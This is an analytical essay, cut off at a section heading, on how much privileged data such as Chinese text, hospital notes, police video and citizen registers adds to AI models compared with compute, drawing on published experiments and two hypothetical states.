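The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of global web content, compared with nearly half for English and 5% for Japanese. These figures come from W3Techs, which tracks the languages and technologies websites use. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% in mid-August.

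These are shares of websites, so a restaurant's single page counts as much as a newspaper's entire archive, and text inside phone apps is not counted. The 1.3% is therefore a poor guide to how much Chinese text exists. If 1.3% of all text were Chinese, the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated would include about 4 trillion tokens of Chinese, an eighth of what one of the two imaginary states uses in a single training run.

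Much Chinese writing is inaccessible to most developers. The Next Web reports, without giving a source, that WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share data with outside developers. Some publishers are also resisting AI training. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning in a new translation that forbids anyone to train AI on the book and threatens legal action. One warning is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the data shortage is widely acknowledged. Even the analysts who told Chen that language data is a "more winnable" arena for China listed scarcity and quality as continuing problems.

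Data on closed platforms is also not necessarily a national advantage. Tencent owns WeChat and might be able to train on its contents, as far as the law and its users' terms allow, but other Chinese developers have about as little access to them as American ones. Companies in State A may hold a great deal of data while the laboratory training the state's best model has almost none of it.

The Next Web suggests that the shortage of Chinese text explains part of the gap between Chinese and American models, but it offers no measurement, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Chinese developers can download the English web, and a proof in English can teach mathematics to a model that will answer in Chinese. American developers have no more public Chinese text than Chinese developers do. The shortage should therefore hurt performance most on subjects such as Chinese law, local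 history and dialects, and much less in mathematics or programming.

If public Chinese text on those subjects is scarce, a developer with access to closed Chinese archives gains more from them than from more English web pages, which supports the case that privileged data helps. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to digitise historical archives, ancient manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects.

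China already has a curated collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, now in its fourth version. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, presumes that it adds books, magazine articles and government documents to web text, and sees ideological control as one of its purposes. Such control could make the collection less useful for training, since a model learns less about a dispute when censors have removed one side.

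Developers can get some of the missing text without a state archive. In an effort called Project Panama, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals, according to The Next Web. A company based anywhere could try the same with Chinese books if it had enough money.

### Making data instead of holding it

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. At the end of his 2019 comparison, *Much Ado About Data*, Sheehan wrote that if such methods proved widely applicable, they could "devalue the relative importance of data" and make advanced chips and research talent more valuable. All five dimensions could then become less important.

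CSET was more cautious. It thought that new approaches, such as synthetic data and few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples, might make large collections of real-world data less relevant, but it was unsure whether they would suit military needs. Language models have since become good at few-shot learning and need far less data about each task than earlier systems did. But they first have to be pre-trained on trillions of tokens of general text, which is far more than earlier systems used and is mostly public.

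Under equal compute, the most damaging objection to State A's advantage may be that State B could generate its own data. Go is a favourable case for this because its rules are short and a program can determine who has won. State A's medical files record how patients fared after treatment, which State B could not work out from a set of rules.

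## How much computing power better data is worth

Neither side of the argument has estimated how much compute State A's archive is worth, and nobody seems to have published a compute multiplier for data of that kind. The closest measured figure is for public text. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han reported in September 2026 that improvements in public training corpora from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in model design and training methods over the same years. If State A's archive also multiplied effective compute by 12, State B would need 1.2 million chips to match State A's 100,000.

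That number does not apply to the two imaginary states. Patel and Han compared corpora that anyone can download, so they measured the gain from choosing public text well, which both states already have.

### The experiment behind the factor of 12

Patel and Han took one openly published training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and each covers the model's internal layout, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The first corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from crawls of the whole web that a trained classifier predicted would improve a model.

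They trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora at five compute budgets, from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens at each budget. Then they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

Plotting score against compute gives one curve per corpus, and the multiplier is a ratio read off two curves. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) has a compact definition, which it applies to model architectures:

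multiplier of B over A = (compute A needs to reach a given level) ÷ (compute B needs to reach the same level)

Suppose a model trained on the 2019 corpus scores 36 (an invented score) with 10<sup>19</sup> operations. With the 2025 corpus, it reaches 36 with about 8.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about one-twelfth as many, so the compute multiplier is 12. The multiplier depends on the score chosen for the comparison. It grows with compute if the newer corpus's curve of score against compute is also steeper, and shrinks towards 1 if the two curves converge.

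At 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus. Predicting each score by adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the corpus accounted for 88% of the variation. A newer recipe therefore seems to add about as many points on an old corpus as on a new one. That makes sense, because a better rule for adjusting parameters helps a model learn from any text, while the corpus determines what there is to learn. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that gains from better datasets were largely independent of training settings. The 88% is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because one very large corpus effect could account for most of the variation by itself. Some of the other 12% is noise, since Patel and Han trained each combination only once.

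The separate point gains from better data and better recipes nearly add up to the joint gain, but multiplying their compute multipliers overstates the joint multiplier. Multiplying 12.0 for data by 3.7 for recipes gives 44, while changing both together yielded a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. If the recipes' 3.7 is counted first, data contributes a factor of only about 4. One possible reason is that the curves are not parallel, so the same ten points are worth more compute in one place than in another. A developer therefore can't assume that better data will multiply other gains by 12.0.

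### Small models and easy tests

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10<sup>19</sup> operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Each hypothetical state's training run uses about 30 million times as many operations.

Patel and Han warn that their data gains may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so each page of spam it learns from displaces something useful, while a large model can train on a lot of junk text and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a frontier run on a heavily filtered corpus would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which tends to work worse than training on a larger, dirtier corpus.

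Li and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they compared ten ways of building a dataset, using models of about 400 million, 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rankings hardly changed with size, and the two smaller models' scores had correlations of 0.885 and 0.919 with the 7-billion-parameter scores. But a ranking can stay the same while the gap between first and last place shrinks, and 7 billion parameters is still far smaller than a frontier model.

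The models were also too small for the experiment to show much about the effect of corpus size, so it mostly compares the contents of the corpora. If the best runs used about 6 billion tokens, even OpenWebText had more than enough text, and UltraFineWeb's much greater volume would have brought no advantage.

The result for the Pile bears more directly on State A, because the Pile resembles a government archive more than the other corpora do. It dates from the middle years and combines 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. It did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile's multiplier on this test was below 1 because each page of patents took the place of a more useful page in a fixed budget. They had to extrapolate to get that multiplier,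 and they expect the Pile, which is much larger, to overtake OpenWebText in bigger training runs. A benchmark on patent law might also have put the Pile ahead.

### Curation and access

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from Common Crawl. Nearly all of the factor of 12 therefore comes from curation, which means selecting, cleaning and weighting text that a developer can already get, rather than from access to text that other developers cannot get.

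*DataComp-LM* isolates the effect of data even more cleanly. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed the training recipe and changed only the dataset. Their best dataset produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. Part of that difference in compute is probably because Meta chose to train a small model for much longer than is efficient. Changing the filter raised MMLU scores from 35% to 44% in otherwise similar training runs. The best filter was a very simple text classifier, and human judgements of quality were of little use in picking good pages.

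Li and colleagues released the dataset, the models and the software, so State B could get all of it the same day. A company that keeps its curation method secret keeps its advantage longer, though rivals can increasingly use models to search for an equally good method.

It isn't clear that a curation multiplier can be used to estimate the value of access, because it could be too high or too low. Curation changes almost every token in the training run, while State A's archive supplies only 2% of the tokens. Repeating the archive six times would raise its share to about 12%, and developers do repeat good sources that often. On tasks that depend on facts missing from the web, however, the archive could be worth far more than any filter.

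State A would also need curation to get much out of its archive. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its builders trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each source, using 28 billion tokens each, and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. In the final mix, they used 77.5 gigabytes of court decisions once, repeated 19.5 gigabytes of scientific papers six times, and kept only a quarter of a 35.5-gigabyte biodiversity library. It would probably be a mistake for a ministry to train first on its largest collections.

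### Experiments that change access

Two groups have compared models trained with and without restricted text while holding the amount of training fixed. Neither group used tax files or intelligence reports, but their experiments are much closer to State A's situation than a comparison of web filters is.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One was trained on a well-known web corpus, and the other on the same corpus without websites whose owners ask AI companies not to crawl them, which removed 8% of the tokens. Across ten general benchmarks, the model with the restricted sites averaged 42.5 and the one without them 42.8. When more than a thousand news publishers were removed as well, the average was 42.6. On general knowledge, then, access to the restricted text had a compute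 multiplier of about 1.

This seems to be because other sites copy the news. Removing the restricted sites lowered the share of documents containing a passage that matched the *New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Nobody republishes State A's hospital notes, so the result probably understates what truly closed data could do. Fan and colleagues did find that the model without the restricted sites was worse at facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims. When they added restricted medical pages back late in training, performance on medical knowledge improved noticeably.

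de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, had access to a real state-held archive. Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit their works with the National Library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers. The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters with and without the publishers' books and newspapers, giving each model the same 256 billion tokens of training. Starting from scratch, the model with the restricted text scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks.

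De la Rosa and colleagues then repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English, and the difference nearly disappeared. They suggest that a model that has already learned from a great deal of text may gain little from more, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar text. State B's position is closer to the second comparison than the first, since it would already have a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens before the lack of State A's archive mattered.

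The 6.73% gap may not be due entirely to the restricted books and newspapers, which supplied only about 26 billion of the roughly 42 billion extra words in the larger corpus. Much of the rest was text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the balance of languages the same. Fiction lowered scores by 1.40%, though it made the model's writing more varied. The 6.73% also can't be converted into a compute multiplier. The researchers trained at only one budget, so their results don't show how much more compute the other model would have needed to close the gap.

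### Data progress and algorithmic progress

Researchers have long divided AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which in practice means everything else. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He says developers moved from raw web pages to synthetic and expert-written text aimed at the abilities they wanted, including those that benchmarks test. He admits that his case rests more on experience in the field than on measurements, and he proposed testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data with fixed compute. Patel and Han's experiment is a small version of that test.

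Their result supports Millidge on public corpora, but most of the data he has in mind is not in those corpora. He means synthetic data, simulated tasks, and the questions and answers that companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts billions of dollars to write. A rich enough rival can also commission some of this data. Tailoring data to benchmarks also makes multipliers harder to interpret. If the training text closely resembles the test, the multiplier on that test can be huge while the model is hardly better at anything else.

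In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds Millidge's argument plausible but far from settled. Ho collected estimates of how many times the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, which range from about 1.1 to 300 with error bars included. His own guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimates vary so much because most rely on a small number of released models whose compute outsiders have to guess. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating a yearly rate from only these two models would give a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or roughly 240 million times.

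None of these figures separates data from algorithms. Ho thinks that data accounts for much of the progress but that the numbers don't quite add up. Patel and Han's gain of 1.51 a year from data is well below Ho's overall guess, though they left out post-training, synthetic data and commissioned data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives a separate rough estimate based on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay breaks this 600-fold saving into guesses of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Since the four guesses have to multiply to 600, an error in one means an error in at least one other. The 8 is close to Patel and Han's 12, but this is only modest support, because both compare text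 linked from Reddit with carefully filtered web pages. The essay also argues that proprietary expert data must help the companies that own it, since they would hardly spend billions on it otherwise, but it doesn't estimate how much the data helps.

### Why an experiment on architecture cannot rule data out

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Millidge. They estimate that pre-training became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they credit 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. The first is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformers behind today's language models. They estimate that this move and the way developers then sized their models together made pre-training 352 times more efficient. The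 second is a better balance between parameters and training tokens, which improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7.

Both changes are scale-dependent, meaning they save proportionally more compute in larger runs. With very small budgets, all the tested changes together saved a factor of only 7.9. The 3,360 figure is an extrapolation to 10<sup>22</sup> operations from curves for models of at most 29 million parameters. If the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

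Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same public web corpus, C4, so they could not measure how much data contributes to improvement. They acknowledge this and cite Patel and Han's experiment as a sign that newer datasets could matter more than older ones.

They could not easily have added other corpora, either, because they measured performance by loss, an average over tokens that is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 for that token, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. Loss works very well for comparing two architectures on the same text. Comparing two corpora by the loss each model reaches on its own kind of text makes little sense, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on identical tax forms would reach a very low loss on tax forms but would have learned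 almost nothing. Testing both models on a third text doesn't fully solve the problem, because the winner may just be the one whose training text was more like the test. Patel and Han therefore used benchmark scores, although those are noisier.

Gundlach and colleagues had to rely on other people's research to estimate the contribution of data. They put it at no more than a factor of 3 and considered this too uncertain to include in their total. Their results and Patel and Han's can both be right, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on fixed data for the architectures of 2012 to 2023, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores on changing data, starting after the move to transformers.

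### What the identity of the developer explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for a lasting advantage in the models companies have released. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, and fitted an equation that explains each score by training compute, release period, developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

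The paper attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and 14 to 18% of the differences between models to the developer. These results don't conflict, because the percentages measure different things.

The 14 to 18% is the share of the spread in scores across the whole collection that is explained by who built each model. Most models in the collection are far from the frontier. Compute also matters here, but it explains 32% of the same spread, far less than 80%.

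The 80 to 90% figure applies only to the best model of a period and is based on how much each part of the equation contributes to its high score. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period with a score of 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, the top model in their last with 84.6%. On the log-odds scale they use, that is an increase of about 2.5. Greater compute contributed 2.9, progress shared by the whole field 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute and developer would predict.

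Neither percentage isolates the effect of data. The developer's share includes private datasets, engineering skill, fine-tuning methods and the use of larger models as teachers. If a whole field adopts a better public corpus, the gain counts as shared progress. The compute figure also includes some of the value of data, since a developer needs more text to use more compute efficiently.

Compute efficiency also varies widely within companies, which is another reason not to treat the developer's share as the value of an archive. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company's models can presumably be trained on much the same private data, so most of this variation must come from something else.

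### American and Chinese models

A shortage of chips can hide a Chinese data advantage, because a model's performance reflects effective compute. Suppose Chinese developers had a third of the American compute and a data multiplier of 3. Their models would perform as well as the American ones, and an outsider might conclude that Chinese data gave them no advantage. If the Chinese models were somewhat behind, the outsider might even conclude that Chinese data was worse.

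Mertens and colleagues' equation allows a comparison of developers at equal training compute. The table uses their formula to convert their developer effects into compute factors. A developer with a factor of 7 needs a seventh of the compute that a typical small developer needs to reach the same score.

| Developer | Country | Compute factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 7 |
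| 01-AI | China | 23 |
| Meta | United States | 5 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 9 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 |
| xAI | United States | 13 |
| Microsoft | United States | about 60 |
| Nvidia | United States | about 60 |

The factors show no clear national pattern. Those of the three Chinese developers differ as much as those of most of the American ones, and the factors for DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Microsoft's very high factor may well come from data, but its Phi models are best known for synthetic data, which doesn't require an archive.

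Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. The training compute for the large closed models is an estimate from a website that tracks AI models. The equation also counts only the operations used to train the model, while a company with more chips can run more experiments and generate more synthetic data beforehand. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments while developing their dataset. Better data is therefore partly a product of compute, so an apparent advantage in data can come from having more chips.

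Distillation complicates these estimates further. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho thinks distillation may also help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. If so, some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese models comes from compute that American labs spent.

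### An experiment that would settle the size of the effect

The simple test of training a model with and without the archive would leave curation and access tangled together. If the engineers cleaned the archive with great care and took the public text as it came, the archive would look better than it is. Four versions of the model would separate the two:

- public text with basic filtering
- public text with the best available filtering
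- public text and the archive, both with basic filtering
- public text and the archive, both with the best available filtering

All four versions should be trained on the same number of tokens, so that the archive replaces public text instead of adding to it. The difference between the second and fourth is the value of access to a competent developer, which is what matters for State A and State B.

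The engineers would have to repeat this at several budgets to get curves. Training each version three times at 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> operations would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total, less than half a percent of either state's training run. If the archive's multiplier fell from 2 to 1.3 to 1.1 as the budgets grew, the engineers would have little reason to expect much from it at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To check a frontier model directly, they could use a method that Fan and colleagues tried, which takes less computing power. They would make two copies of a nearly finished model and finish training both, adding the archive to only one.

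The tests should range from the kind of work found in the archive to mathematics. People who had no part in choosing the filters should write the questions, because otherwise the filters may end up tuned to the test. A separate comparison for post-training should test graded tasks drawn from the archive against an equal number that State B could commission or generate.

Only State A could run the full experiment, because no one else has the archive. It would also have good reasons to keep the result secret.

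## What government, medical, financial and military records add to a model

No government has published an experiment of that kind, so the evidence about which archives help comes from narrower cases. The most careful study is about police video in China, and more studies cover hospital records than any other type of archive.

### Police video and Chinese face recognition

A company that analyses video for a city's police gains access to street footage that nobody can buy. It can train a face-matching algorithm on that footage, then reuse it in a product that tracks shoppers in a store. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether such reuse is common enough to be detectable in the companies' output.

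The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software and looked for them in almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 of the firms, the first contract came from the police or another public security body. The economists could not tell from the contracts how much data a firm received, so they used a proxy, the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that the prefecture (an administrative area, usually around one large city) had bought before the contract date. They called a contract "data-rich" if its prefecture was above the median and "data-scarce" otherwise. They preferred cameras per resident to a simple count because a dense network films the same face many times, and face-matching algorithms need repeated images of the same face, but the simple count gave similar results.

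They measured output with the official register of new software. A neural network classified the products by intended customer with a median accuracy of 72%, so the count of commercial products is noisy.

Firms that win police contracts differ from firms that don't, so a plain comparison would confuse the effect of data with the effect of being a strong company. Beraja and colleagues therefore used a triple-differences design. They measured how each firm's output changed after its first police contract, relative to the trend among firms at other stages, and then compared the changes for data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Three years after the contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, compared with about 7.7 more for firms with data-rich contracts. The difference of 1.9 products, about 20% of the level before the contract, is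 the estimated effect of the extra data. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9, and halfway through the period the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Firms with data-rich contracts also increased their output of government software by 2.9 products more than firms with data-scarce contracts, so their commercial growth did not come at the expense of government work.

Several other things could produce the same pattern, and the economists tested the obvious ones:

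- **Stronger firms.** Winners of data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, $35 million on average against $20 million. But their output had not been growing faster beforehand, and adjusting for age, capital, funding and earlier output hardly changed the estimate.
- **Money and markets.** Places with many cameras may be richer and pay more. Adjusting for the value of the contract, local income and the tasks in the contract made little difference.
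- **Reputation.** A police contract may impress other customers. The effect remained among subsidiaries whose parent group already had a government contract, for which one more should bring little new prestige.
- **Connections.** The effect also survived when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, or every contract from a firm's home province.
- **Practice with large datasets.** Firms with data-rich contracts also released more storage and data-management software, so they were learning something besides face-matching. Adjusting for how well placed each firm was to gain from such practice barely moved the result.

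The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that state-held data helped Chinese companies make more commercial products, but much weaker evidence that it helped them make better models. The researchers counted products, so a firm with five mediocre products scores higher than a firm with one excellent product. They did not measure how accurately the software recognised faces or how much compute went into training it, so we can't work out a compute multiplier from their figures. Every firm in the sample was Chinese, so the comparison also doesn't show how far police footage put China ahead of other countries.

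### Hospital notes at NYU Langone

Hospital records have produced something closer to a controlled comparison. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, trained a family of language models called Lang1 from scratch, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The training mix drew equally on public web text and on 80 billion tokens of the group's own notes on 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes the models and reports their scores.

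The team tested the models on five predictions hospitals want from an admission or discharge note: whether the patient will die in hospital, how long they will stay, whether they will be readmitted within 30 days, how heavy their burden of chronic illness is, and whether the insurer will refuse to pay. The test notes came from 2024, after the pre-training data ended.

General-purpose models that had never trained on these tasks did well only at predicting deaths, where the best AUC was 0.94. On the other four tasks, their AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5). These models included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on notes with known outcomes, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best of them on every task. Its AUC was less than 0.02 higher for deaths and nearly 0.24 higher for insurance refusals.

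The gap between those two tasks makes sense because medical knowledge is plentiful on the web, and anyone who has it can tell from a good admission note that a patient is in danger. Whether a claim will fail depends on the habits of particular insurers and on how one hospital group fills in its paperwork, which hardly anyone has described publicly.

Comparing a tuned model with untuned ones, though, mixes the effects of two kinds of privileged data, the 80 billion tokens of notes and the smaller sets of notes with an outcome attached. Jiang and colleagues partly separated them by fine-tuning two general models on the same outcomes. Lang1-1B still scored 3.6 to 6.8 points higher. One of the general models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, is about the same size but had trained on 9 trillion tokens of public text, compared with 314.5 billion tokens for Lang1-1B. By the rule of thumb for training compute,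 Meta used about 29 times as many operations and got a worse model for this purpose. That would put the compute multiplier of the notes at 29 or more on these five tasks.

There is good reason not to apply that number to a frontier model. Meta trained its small model far beyond the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, so much of the 29-fold difference improved the model very little. A fairer comparison would use a large general model with full fine-tuning, but no one has run it. The other general model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters, and fully tuning it required more memory than the team had. They instead used LoRA, which needs less memory because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They also cut every note to 512 tokens, about 400 words, during fine-tuning, which left a large model's ability to read long documents unused.

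The experiment also shows that, for the same number of tokens, notes with outcomes raised Lang1's scores on the hospital tasks far more than additional notes without them. Throughout pre-training, those scores stayed close to chance, even as the model's reading comprehension improved. Predicting the next word of a discharge note evidently doesn't teach a model who will be readmitted. Pre-training on the notes mostly reduced the number of outcomes the model needed to learn from. State A would therefore gain more from linking its files to what happened afterwards than from pre-training on them all.

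Records from other hospitals turned out to be a good substitute for a hospital's own. Jiang and colleagues tuned Lang1-1B on New York outcomes and tested it on intensive-care patients in Boston, where it came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of the version tuned on Boston's records. Most AI companies can't access notes like these, but every state has hospitals. If New York's records can substitute for Boston's, State B may be able to get much of the same benefit from its own patients, as long as it keeps usable records and lets developers train on them.

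None of this took much compute. Training Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 chips, which would cost about $180,000 at rental prices. The run used around 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of State A's training run.

### Larger collections of patient records

Epic, an American company whose software hospitals use to keep records, has trained models on a much larger collection. Only health systems that contribute data may use the collection. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Epic's Comet models, which were trained on the records of 118 million patients. The training data consists of about 151 billion tokens representing coded events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. Comet predicts a patient's next event the way a language model predicts the next token. To estimate a patient's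 risk of a stroke within three years, it generates many possible futures for that patient and calculates the share that include a stroke.

Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models that Epic had trained for each task separately, although it did worse on every diagnosis prediction for patients with high cholesterol. Its scores rose as it grew from 62 million to 1 billion parameters. Epic had trained the other models on its records too, so the comparison measures differences in method and doesn't measure the benefit of access to the records.

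In Comet, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was far higher than the ratio of about 20 for ordinary text. The largest model used 1.7 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters, or 1,700 per parameter, which required about 11 passes through the data. If that ratio held at larger sizes, spending State A's 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on medical events alone would take about 290 trillion tokens. Even a collection covering 118 million people is enough only for a small model. Stanford HAI places generative models of health records roughly where language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and warns doctors against treating their simulated futures as reliable predictions.

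General-purpose models have become better at reading medical records. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), researchers replaced medical codes with plain descriptions and used general models to turn each patient's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. They then trained a separate predictor of outcomes on the embeddings. On 15 tasks, this did as well as a specialised model pre-trained on health records. The general models needed no private medical data, although the predictor still had to be trained on patients' recorded outcomes.

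Training on public text and training on patient records also work well together. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) presents tEHR, a method that continues a general language model's pre-training on patient records, then fine-tunes it for one prediction. Prompting alone did poorly. The full method did better than alternatives that used only the general model's embeddings, and its results depended partly on what the model already knew about the words for each condition. For example, the model had learned what diabetes is from public text, and it then learned from the records what tends to happen to diabetic patients.

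### Foresight and the English health service

England has a bigger and more complete archive of patient records than NYU Langone, but has had more trouble using it. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future illnesses and treatment, from the records of about 57 million people. They removed the names and trained the model inside a secure system run by NHS England, which runs the public health service. According to King's College London, the health service still controls both the data and the model. The news site DESIblitz reports that the team started from Meta's Llama 2 and used 10 billion health events from 2018 to 2023.

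*Foresight* (2022) describes earlier versions trained on much smaller collections of records, from two London hospital trusts and from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients in Boston. These models forecast a patient's next disorders, symptoms, drugs and procedures, and could continue a timeline for as long as the user wanted. The national version was a pilot to find out what covering the whole population would add.

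In June 2025 family doctors objected that the training data for NHS England's Foresight AI project included records they had supplied for research on Covid-19. Family doctors in England share legal responsibility for these records. RCGP (2025), the doctors' professional college, backed a call for the health service to stop processing the data and report itself to the privacy regulator. NHS England then paused the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. medConfidential (2025), a campaign group for medical privacy, also complained to the regulator. It pointed out that the health service had assembled the dataset during the pandemic for Covid purposes only, and that the dataset holds the coded medical history of every patient who has not opted out. In July 2026 NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project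 as "currently paused".

No published national score shows how much 57 million records improve a model. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) goes further, stating that the preprint of a "flagship project", apparently Foresight, contains no evidence of success. The group opposes this use of the records, so it is not a neutral source. Still, Foresight has so far provided more evidence about permission to use such records than about their effect on performance. A state can hold one of the best medical archives in the world and have a model trained on it that nobody may develop further.

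### Citizen registers

Records of income, schooling, marriage and residence are closer to what people usually mean by citizen data. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a transformer that treated such records as a kind of language. It represented the lives of Danish residents from 2008 to 2015 as sequences of events and used them to predict early deaths and aspects of personality.

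*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that has since tested this approach against simpler ones. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the first round they used a survey of about 1,400 people. In the second, twelve teams had access to a national supercomputer and to national register data on about 4 million people for training. The competition scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model identifies most of the people who had a child and is usually right when it predicts that someone will have one.

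| Method | Data | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple formula with age, partner, children and education | Registers | 0.19 |
| Best model, trained on a sample as small as the survey | Registers | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned version of life2vec | Registers | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned large language model | Registers | 0.57 |
| Best model (an ensemble of decision trees) | Registers | 0.59 |
| Formula with only people's stated plans for children | Survey | 0.64 |
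| Best model (also decision trees) | Survey | 0.76 |

The survey scores are inflated because a larger share of people had a child in the survey than in the registers, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues got 0.63 for the best survey model, barely better than the register model. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors, though it was trained on about a thousand people and the register model on 4 million.

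The registers contain no record of whether people want a child, and nothing else in the survey could replace that answer. Sivak and colleagues found that going from a survey-sized sample to the whole country raised the score from 0.50 to 0.59, but gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. Chance doesn't explain the low score, since they estimate that the randomness of conception and pregnancy would still allow a score of about 0.88 to 0.96.

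This result fits the sceptics' argument about tax returns. It also suggests that a language model is the wrong tool for this kind of archive. Ensembles of decision trees are decades old and need very little compute, so a ministry can use them to make predictions from its registers without a frontier model. A frontier model would probably learn little from the registers.

### Financial documents

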